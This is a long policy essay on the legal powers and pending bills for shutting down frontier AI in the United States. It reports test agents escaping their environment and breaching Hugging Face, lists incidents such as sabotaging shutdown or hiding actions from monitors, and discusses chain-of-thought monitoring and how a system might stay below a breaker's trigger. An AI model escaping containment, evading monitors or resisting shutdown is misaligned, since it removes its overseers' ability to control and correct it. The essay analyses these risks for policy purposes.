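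Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to advise the Justice Department on national security, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face but objects to how the government used it. He calls the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. He argues that Congress has to write the standards and the procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

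Companies need to know beforehand what evidence the law requires, especially in an emergency, because a company with ninety minutes to comply can't find out whether the government's evidence is good. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should have the power to block a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that month that the government should be able to do so if outside assessors found the model unacceptably risky, provided that the law also guarded against political favouritism.

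Even if a court upheld the June order, export law would make a poor emergency switch. A company that could check its users' citizenship could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. Export law would also do little to stop a model that an American developer runs in the United States for its own tests, which is how the July attack on Hugging Face began. And the regulations generally exempt published software, which would include most open-weight models.

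### Declaring an emergency

Several of the President's other powers become available only after he declares an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets him do so by proclamation and doesn't define "emergency". He must name the statutes he intends to use and notify Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a resolution, but needs two-thirds of both houses if he vetoes it.

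The Act gives the President no power over private companies. It only lets him use powers granted by other laws. He could declare an AI emergency in minutes, but the declaration alone would not shut down any machines.

The emergency orders in the nuclear football, called presidential emergency action documents, include draft proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress. Officials could prepare one for an AI shutdown, which would save hours of drafting and give government lawyers time to look for weaknesses. Once signed, the order would have no more legal force than the statute or constitutional power behind it. Because these documents are secret, outside lawyers couldn't test its legal basis.

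### Closing communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) is titled "War powers of President". It treats radio and wire differently, and the difference is important for AI.

The President can close any radio station after he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency. A serious AI attack would easily qualify. AI models don't run at radio stations, but the same power extends to devices that emit radio waves and could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Congress clarified this part in 1951 out of concern that an enemy could use American signals. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests that the power could conceivably cover computers running AI that helps with navigation, but describes this use as unlikely and wholly unprecedented.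 The history of the clause supports that judgement.

Data centres mostly connect by cable, and the rule for wire is much narrower. Congress added it in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It applies only after the President proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He can then close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have the equipment removed.

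In a war, the President could probably use this power to make a telecoms carrier cut a data centre's links. It is less clear that he could close the data centre itself, because computing an answer is different from transmitting it. An attack by an American company's runaway AI agents would also be hard to describe as a threat of war. He would have a better case if a hostile government had launched the agents, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a President on whether a threat of war exists.

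The penalties are also out of date. A company that wilfully disobeyed would face a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to harm the country or help a foreign country. By comparison, Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion in June. An executive might take the law more seriously, since an individual can go to prison for a year.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the President's powers under section 706 of the Communications Act as sweeping and perhaps troubling. That description fits the powers over telephone networks, but those over AI are less certain. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that courts would let the government use the Act to make companies submit new models for vetting. An emergency shutdown is closer to the section's purpose than vetting, but the President could order one for systems connected by cable only during a war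 or the threat of one.

### Foreign threats, factories and the grid

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the emergency law that presidents use most often, mainly for sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use this power against a Chinese AI company's business in the United States, or perhaps to cut off an American company's foreign customers from a model. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

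In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the President's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. A ban on foreign access to AI systems would fit the wording better than tariffs did, because the Act expressly allows him to prohibit transactions. But the Act concerns foreign dealings, and a Court that read "regulate" so narrowly is unlikely to let him use the Act to stop an American company from serving American customers.

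The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic companies. Under its first title, the President can make them put government contracts ahead of other work, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The Mercatus Center quotes a definition of national defence that includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. So the government might order a data centre to run an urgent defence job on all its chips, which would push a dangerous model off them. The Institute for Law & AI raises the more direct possibility of ordering a company to work on something other than a dangerous model.

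Critics object that the Act is about production and can't be used to restrict anything. The government could cite a partial precedent from 1942, when the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to more useful work. The board used the kind of wartime allocation power on which Congress later modelled this title. But it wanted to put the miners and machinery to use elsewhere, whereas in an AI emergency the government would mainly want to shut computers down. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, not even during the pandemic.

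The Act's main powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025. Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026) reports that Trump invoked the Act in April 2026 to help build energy infrastructure, so his lawyers evidently considered at least part of it still in force.

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act comes closest to giving the government a lawful way to cut a data centre's power. If the President finds in writing that there is a "grid security emergency", the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The orders can bind the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. They last up to 15 days, and the President can extend them by making a new finding.

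But a grid security emergency means an attack or a solar storm that disrupts the grid or is about to, and the Secretary's orders must protect or restore the grid's reliability. The Secretary might be able to order a data centre disconnected if rogue agents running there were attacking power stations, but could not if they were attacking hospitals or banks. That limit is consistent with the legal gap Colgan and colleagues found.

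### An order to stop everyone within the hour

Suppose the President orders every frontier developer to stop all its models within the hour, including those in internal testing or training. Instead of relying on these statutes, he says the Constitution gives him the power to protect the country.

President Truman made a similar claim in April 1952. A national steel strike was about to begin while American troops were fighting in Korea, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorised this. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

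Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him alone power over the matter.

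Congress has not authorised the hypothetical order. Export law might support the part that concerns foreign users, but the order goes well beyond them.

The President's lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent, which puts him in the zone of twilight. This argument is respectable because Congress has passed no law on AI shutdowns either way, and a failed bill is weak evidence of what Congress wants, since bills fail for many reasons. The lawyers would also argue that presidents may repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress. That argument would be strongest if the agents were attacking military systems and the order lasted only a day or two.

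The companies would reply that Congress has already set limits on emergency shutdowns. Section 706 lets the President close radio stations in any national emergency, but wire facilities only in war or under the threat of it. Section 215A confines emergency orders to protecting the grid. A President who shuts down data centres in peacetime is arguably taking a power that Congress considered and withheld. The Court gave weight to this sort of argument in 1952, because Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

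The companies would probably win against the order as written, because it stops every frontier model, including those unconnected to the attack. An order against one model that was visibly causing serious harm would have a better chance, but the outcome would still be uncertain, since Truman lost in court despite a war and a looming steel shortage.

### Speech, fair procedure and payment

Even with a statute behind it, a shutdown order would have to respect the Constitution's protection of speech and property.

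The First Amendment problem is prior restraint, an official order that stops speech before it happens. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, but that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint. The weights only control a computer's operations, whereas customers use the running model to write and learn.

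Whether a shutdown order survived a free-speech challenge would depend largely on why the government gave it. If the order was meant to stop AI agents from breaking into hospital computer systems, any loss of speech would be a side effect. An order to stop a model because of what it told people would be harder to defend, and one that punished a company for its opinions would be harder still. Anthropic accused the Pentagon of punishing it in this way by labelling it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

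Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property or business, but there is an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials condemn food they believed was rotten without a hearing first, since the owner could sue afterwards. A President could likewise stop a model before holding a hearing. The hearing would have to follow promptly, and to answer the order the company would need to know the reasons for it, which the June letter did not give.

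The companies would also want compensation. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but an order to stop using property is often not a taking. When officials took over a coal mine during the Second World War, the Supreme Court made the government pay for the losses. The owners of the closed gold mines also sued, but in 1958 the Court gave them nothing because the government had never taken possession of the mines. Section 706 likewise provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but has no such provision for when the President closes one.

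A company that had to stop its models for a week would probably bear the loss itself. If the government doesn't have to cover that loss, a President has less reason to avoid ordering a shutdown by mistake.

### Whether a court could act in time

A company could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order the same evening, as the steel companies did in 1952. A judge refused them the next day. Another judge ruled for them three weeks later, and the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure. That was very fast for the Supreme Court, but companies would have only an hour under the hypothetical AI order.

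A company would therefore have to decide, before any judge had ruled, whether to obey. Wilfully violating export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so most executives would obey and challenge the order later.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued the government, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law and IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Such cases are harder to win because export law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual kind of suit against a federal agency.

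A week after Legion sued, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The government could then argue that the case was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to decide. In a dispute over export licences, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal for this reason after the State Department ended the policy at issue. Legion could ask for the exception that courts sometimes make for short-lived actions that are likely to happen again. But a government that always withdraws its orders before judgement can use a doubtful power many times without a court ruling against it.

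Courts are more useful against a long shutdown. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes. But in April an appeals court refused to pause the supply-chain designation, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*.

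The government could also ask a judge for a warrant. In 2021 a federal court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private computers without telling the owners first. If officials knew which rented server was running a rogue agent, they might get a similar warrant within hours. That would be much safer legally than relying on the President's inherent powers.

The threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply, and courts don't review requests that companies accept. After the June shutdown, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. The administration approved a broad launch of the model in July.

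### What he could stop now

The table gives a judgement on each level of shutdown as the law stood in late 2026.

| What the President wants to stop | Best legal basis now | Would he need a new statute? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that federal agencies use | His authority over the executive branch | No |
| One rogue agent on a known server | A court warrant | Probably not |
| Foreign access to one model | The Export Control Reform Act | Perhaps not, but a court might disagree |
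| One model for everyone, including Americans | The Defense Production Act, at a stretch | Yes, to be safe |
| All frontier models, including internal use and training | A claim of inherent power | Yes |
| A data centre's network links | Section 706, in war or under the threat of it | Yes, in peacetime |
| A data centre's power | Section 215A, if the grid is under attack | Yes, in any other emergency |
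| AI chips, through operating licences | Export rules, for chips sold abroad | Yes, for chips used at home |
| The American part of the internet | Section 706, in war or under the threat of it | Yes, in peacetime |

The President could get some of the missing power by agreement. Courts have given presidents wide latitude to set conditions on federal contracts, so he could require any AI company that sells to the government to keep a working off-switch and use it when he declares an emergency. The Defense Production Act also lets him approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects participants from antitrust suits, so rival developers could promise in advance to stop together. The safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Either kind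 of agreement would bind only the companies that accepted it, and a company that thought the President was wrong might still refuse to stop and defend its refusal in court.

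## Who should hold the power to order a shutdown

The President would need a new statute to order most kinds of shutdown, so Congress can choose who gets that power. It could name the President, a department, the AI companies, or a court or panel. It could also require software that stops a system without waiting for a human order. Among other questions about kill switches, Frazier and his co-author, Lisa Klaassen, ask who would activate them. The three main shutdown bills of 2026 all differ on this point, and none gives the switch to the President.

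### The Homeland Security design

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

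The U.S. House of Representatives draft that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July, covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year while offering it to others. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary would revise these definitions every year, and so could widen the law's coverage without going back to Congress.

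The secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
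- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires a minimum amount of harm. A coding agent that hid a skipped test from its monitoring software would arguably count as the third. A secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could therefore probably find a reason. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and a skipped test would hardly justify a worldwide shutdown.

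None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, because testers often provoke bad behaviour and every successful test would otherwise be a covered incident. But the July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident like that one, which also involved a model OpenAI had not released.

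The draft probably would not cover the attack that OpenAI disclosed. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That is a decent argument, although the draft does not define "other structured testing" that way. The revenue threshold is a harder obstacle, since an unreleased model has no customers and earns nothing. The draft predates the disclosure by eight days, which may explain the gap. Congress could close it by covering internal models and ending the testing exclusion once a system escapes its test environment.

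A company would also have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the department, so an official with the power to act in minutes might not hear of the problem for two weeks.

A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines for leaving it on. The secretary would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing the fine. Executives would probably be more afraid of a court order, which the draft lets the secretary ask the Attorney General to seek.

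Lieu cites the June order against Anthropic in arguing that a department should hold the power. In an opinion piece, he says the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered no graduated options, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". He is right about procedure, and a department can write it in advance, hire people who understand the systems and rehearse with the companies.

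The President could fire the secretary for refusing to give an order, but that would be hard to do quietly. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and lost their jobs, and Nixon found a third official to do it the same evening. The outcry helped to end his presidency. A department might delay a determined President by only a few hours, but its resistance would make a bad order much more damaging to him.

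Naming the secretary rather than the President also makes an order easier to challenge in court. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the general statute for suing federal agencies over their decisions does not cover the President. Congress could name the President and still allow such challenges, but it would have to write a right of review into the law.

### Leaving the switch with the companies

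The AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Representative Tom Kean, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

The company's engineers know the system and can usually reach it first. Leaving the decision with them also avoids giving officials a new power they could abuse, but the company may not want to shut the system down.

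A company may be unable to stop its own system even when it has every reason to. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. Kennedy's bill addresses that kind of failure by making companies build a working switch before they need one, but it does nothing about a company that is able to stop its model and chooses not to.

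When Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, Rand Paul objected, and a single objection blocks such a request. Paul thought an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* reported that members of both parties had reservations about the bill.

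Paul's worry is reasonable if the law doesn't say which models count as advanced. A threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would deal with most of it, because a clinic's prescription software doesn't cost $100 million to train. The clinic might still lose a tool that relied on a larger model, but giving customers a backup is a better response to that risk than having no switch.

Kennedy's bill would also help a President who had an AI football, because a shutdown order would do little if the company receiving it had no reliable way to shut down its AI systems.

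### A new department, and California's attempts

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and give a new federal department the power to disconnect AI systems or make them inoperative.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a good precedent for giving a specialist regulator this kind of power. In March 1987 it ordered the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut the plant down, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Its inspectors and technical staff already knew the plant, and nobody needed to bring the case to the President. An AI department could build up the same knowledge of a few large companies.

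That would take years, though, and Congress would first have to agree to the rest of the bill. Many people who would accept an emergency switch don't want a ban or a pause. Sanders and Casar would reply that a switch comes too late for a superintelligent system, so preventing it from existing matters more. That is a strong reply if they are right about the danger, but it is an argument for the ban, and Congress could create the department without the ban.

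In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant halting training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

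Newsom's objection also applies to Lieu's bill, which uses the same $100 million figure. Size is only a rough guide to danger, as he argued, but a shutdown duty works best for large models because their developers run them centrally and can stop them.

In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He issued an order on AI in September 2026, but a governor's order mainly directs state agencies. A lasting requirement that private companies build an off-switch would normally need a statute. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw the order.

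Congress might also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing frontier models, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Off-switch requirements don't obviously fall into any of those categories. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

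| Measure | Who would decide to stop a system | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Not law. It was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Not law. Paul blocked the attempt to fast-track it. |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | Not law. It had no timetable for a vote in September. |
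| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Dead. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. |

In mid-September few senators expected any AI bill to advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Lieu's bill has the best prospects of the three. House Democrats, who take control in January, have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. He wants the bill to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again, and it would still need approval from the Senate and from a President who says he is the only guardrail AI needs.

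### The case for the President

No detailed public argument for a presidential AI switch has turned up, but a good one would probably have four premises.

1. A serious AI emergency would be national.
2. The government would have minutes or hours to respond, not days.
3. Only somebody whom voters elected should be able to stop a private service that millions of people rely on.
4. One person can decide faster than several.

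The President is the only official elected by the whole country, so if all four premises are true he looks like the natural choice.

The first premise is plausible for the worst cases, since no governor could handle an attack on banks or hospitals in many states. But a national emergency doesn't always need a presidential decision. On 11 September 2001 Ben Sliney was running the federal air traffic command centre on his first day in that job. Without waiting for the President, he ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 landed safely. Controllers talk to pilots all day, and pilots are used to obeying them. An official responsible for AI would lack these advantages but could gain some of them through regular drills with the companies.

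Speed, the subject of the second and fourth premises, is a weaker argument for giving the President this power than it first appears. If there are only minutes to act, the company's engineers will have to act first, while several days would give the secretary time to consult and a judge time to read the evidence. As a guess, suppose the company needs half an hour to stop a model, the President needs one hour to order it stopped, and the secretary needs three. The President's speed would then matter only if the company had failed to stop the model and the damage became irreversible after one hour but before three.

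Some emergencies will fall into that gap, but a better procedure at the department would shrink it. The President can also act quickly only if he is already paying attention. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the White House's public response was that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

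The third premise is the most attractive. Stopping a service used by tens of millions of people is a serious use of government power, and it seems wrong to leave it to an official most of them have never heard of. But voters also elect Congress, which can set the conditions beforehand and let an appointed official apply them, as it does for most of the government. Elections are also a weak check on a second-term President, who cannot run again.

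Many Americans worry about AI, but it's unclear whom they would trust with a shutdown switch. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll, published by Politico, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half said that development should pause. No poll on who should hold the power has turned up. Even if most people wanted a switch, they might disagree about whether this President, or the next one, should have it.

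A better argument for the President is that only he can weigh all the effects of a broad shutdown and give orders to everyone involved. Stopping every frontier model could interrupt hospitals, banks and the armed forces' own AI, and it might alarm China. The Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't command the military or run foreign policy. This argument seems right to me for the widest shutdowns, but it gives no reason to send the President a decision about one company's misbehaving agent.

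### Punishing a company, or silencing one

A President with the power to shut down dangerous AI systems could also use it against a company he dislikes. Even if he never used it, a company that depends on one model for most of its income would think carefully before criticising, suing or refusing him, because he could switch that model off immediately.

The danger is clearer during an election. Suppose that three weeks before a vote, a popular chatbot's answers about the President's record infuriate him. He announces that foreign hackers have compromised it, says the evidence is secret and suspends it for ten days. Even if the accusation is false, millions of people lose the service while they are deciding how to vote, and a court ruling in December would come too late to help them.

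The safeguards in Lieu's bill might not work quickly enough. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The draft doesn't require the company to wait for that reply before going to the federal appeals court in Washington, so its best hope would be to persuade the judges to pause the order within days.

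Supporters of a switch can reply that presidents already have ways to hurt a company, including export controls, federal contracts and investigations. A statute with clear conditions might reduce the risk of abuse, because judges could check an order against those conditions. This is a good argument for a carefully written law, but it doesn't support a switch whose main appeal is that the President can act at once and explain the decision later.

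Unpredictable orders can also do harm even when nobody intends to abuse them. In a letter released by Sen. Gillibrand's office, a group of senators backed serious action against the misuse of frontier AI but warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". They feared such restrictions would make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable than American ones.

### The dispute over military use

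The government's dispute with Anthropic illustrates these arguments. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon gave the company the supply-chain label, which is meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

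Critics of a presidential switch can point to how the Pentagon treated Anthropic after the company refused it. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but instead it used a security power that could also drive away Anthropic's other customers. Early court rulings were split, so the legal question is not settled.

Supporters can draw a different lesson, that elected officials should have the last word on when important AI systems run and when they stop. A private company run by unelected executives was setting limits on what the armed forces could do. If a company can refuse a use in peacetime, it might withdraw its model in the middle of a war.

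Supporters have a point about the military's own systems, and Trump's June memo against disabling them follows the same reasoning. But keeping those systems running doesn't require the power to shut down everyone else's. On whether the government should have that power, the dispute supports the critics more, because officials used a security label against a company whose policies they opposed.

A President might also fail to use the switch when he should, because he wants to protect an ally's company or thinks the danger is a hoax. That matters much more if only he can give the order, so Congress should let the company and the secretary stop a dangerous system without his consent.

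### Asking a judge

A court would be the hardest body for a President to bully, because he can't fire federal judges. An expert panel would understand the technology better, but its independence would be less secure. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance agency at will, despite a law meant to protect her, so Congress can't be sure that similar protection for AI officials would survive.

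Going to a judge for a shutdown order takes time. Someone has to find one, explain what the model is doing and give the company a chance to answer. A court that required all this before anyone could act would be useless against an attack that spreads in an hour.

Under American surveillance law, the government normally needs approval from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap first but must apply to the court within seven days. An AI statute could similarly let the secretary suspend a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

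This would reverse the default in Lieu's draft, which sets no expiry date for orders and treats the secretary's silence as a refusal to reconsider. Officials would have to justify keeping a model offline, instead of the company having to win a case to get it back online. It would also provide the independent authorisation and automatic expiry that Wasinger and Yang want.

Critics of the surveillance court complain that it usually hears only the government's side and approves nearly everything. An AI court could do better because the company already knows about the order, so it could appear and argue against it. The judge could also appoint a technical expert to check the government's evidence. Some judges would still defer to any official who cited national security, but even they would require the government to write down its reasons.

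### Automatic breakers

Congress could also make the first shutdown automatic. American stock exchanges already halt trading this way. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and if it falls 20 per cent, trading stops for the day. The halt doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the fall is justified, so no one can choose to spare a favoured company.

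An automatic AI breaker might stop an agent that tried to copy model weights or contacted a computer outside its test environment. It would act faster than any official and without personal hostility. OpenAI is already working towards automatic shutdowns for severe problems, so a law could build on something companies already want.

A fixed trigger for a shutdown can change the behaviour it is meant to control. In January 2016 China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker, which halted trading when prices fell too far, and suspended it within a week. Many observers thought it had made the falls worse because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. An AI system that could work out its trigger point might stay just below it. An attacker might set off the shutdown on purpose to take a hospital's software offline.

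Those problems are much smaller if the breaker stops only one agent or one test, and only until a person has looked at it. If the alarm is false, the company loses some work. A breaker that could stop every model in the country would need a far better trigger than anybody has now.

The size of the shutdown should determine who can order it. Software or an engineer should be able to stop a single agent immediately. The Secretary of Homeland Security could suspend one company's models for up to 72 hours, and a judge would decide on anything longer. Only the President should be able to order a shutdown of every frontier model, because it would affect the armed forces and relations with other countries. That order should also expire within 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The President would probably give such an order rarely, if ever, and the Department of Homeland Security and the companies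 would do most of the preparation.

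## When a shutdown would be justified

A statute can specify who may order a shutdown, but that person still has to decide whether a particular danger justifies one. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the United States used its new power in the June order against Anthropic without a doctrine for when a shutdown is justified, and that nobody had an independent technical standard for checking the two sides' accounts. A President in the same position would need to know, in time to act, how likely the danger was to be real and whether a shutdown would do more harm than it prevented.

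### What anyone knew in July

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios reported earlier warning signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The last column of the table is a judgement based on the generous assumption that each company immediately told the President everything it knew.

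| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the President could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw test agents using the internet without permission | Some agents had broken the rules of a test |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue | OpenAI had looked into a problem and seen no need to stop |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Probably nothing until Hugging Face noticed an intruder |
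| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An unidentified AI system had broken into a major AI platform |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping tests | OpenAI had a serious problem on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | Which company's agents were responsible |

An AI football would have done little to speed up the response to the attack. A portable device saves minutes between a decision and an order, but OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began.

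Suppose the President had wanted to act on 16 July anyway. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, so the President would not have known which company to name in his order. He could have stopped every American frontier model, which by luck would have included the right one. That would have done some good, because the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. But on the evidence he had, the attacker could equally have been running an open-weight model on its own machines, which the order would not have stopped.

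OpenAI already had some of the missing information. On 5 July its security team began investigating a related fault. OpenAI later admitted that the leaders of that response did not know about the unauthorised contact between agents that colleagues had seen in May. They fixed the fault and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. A presidential shutdown could fail in the same way if engineers restarted the machines without understanding what had gone wrong.

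A reporting law would help, though slowly. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a companion bill from Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress. If the seven days had started on 20 July, the department might not have heard from OpenAI until 27 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

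### Whether better monitoring would help

The July attack may have been an unusually bad case. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it works on a problem. OpenAI had similar monitors before the attack but did not run them on these tests.

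Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under procedures OpenAI announced in August, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so the company should pause a dangerous run within about an hour. A pause that fast on 10 July would have prevented the attack that Hugging Face disclosed.

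This is a good reply, but OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it already understood. During its investigation it adjusted them to catch the kinds of behaviour the agents had shown, so they ought to do well on that incident and may do worse on the next one. Fortune also notes research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

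METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, Axios reported.

Even a perfect monitor would mainly help the company. An engineer who learns that agents are misbehaving in a test can pause it, and loses little if the alarm is false. A President who received the same alert on 10 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, would have learned only that some agents had broken their rules, which would hardly justify closing a service used by millions of people. An earlier warning is likely to come with less information, and Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, told Hall that people might have to decide on a shutdown before they had all of it.

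### Nuclear false alarms

Officials running nuclear warning systems have faced this problem for decades. Three of their false alarms are especially well known.

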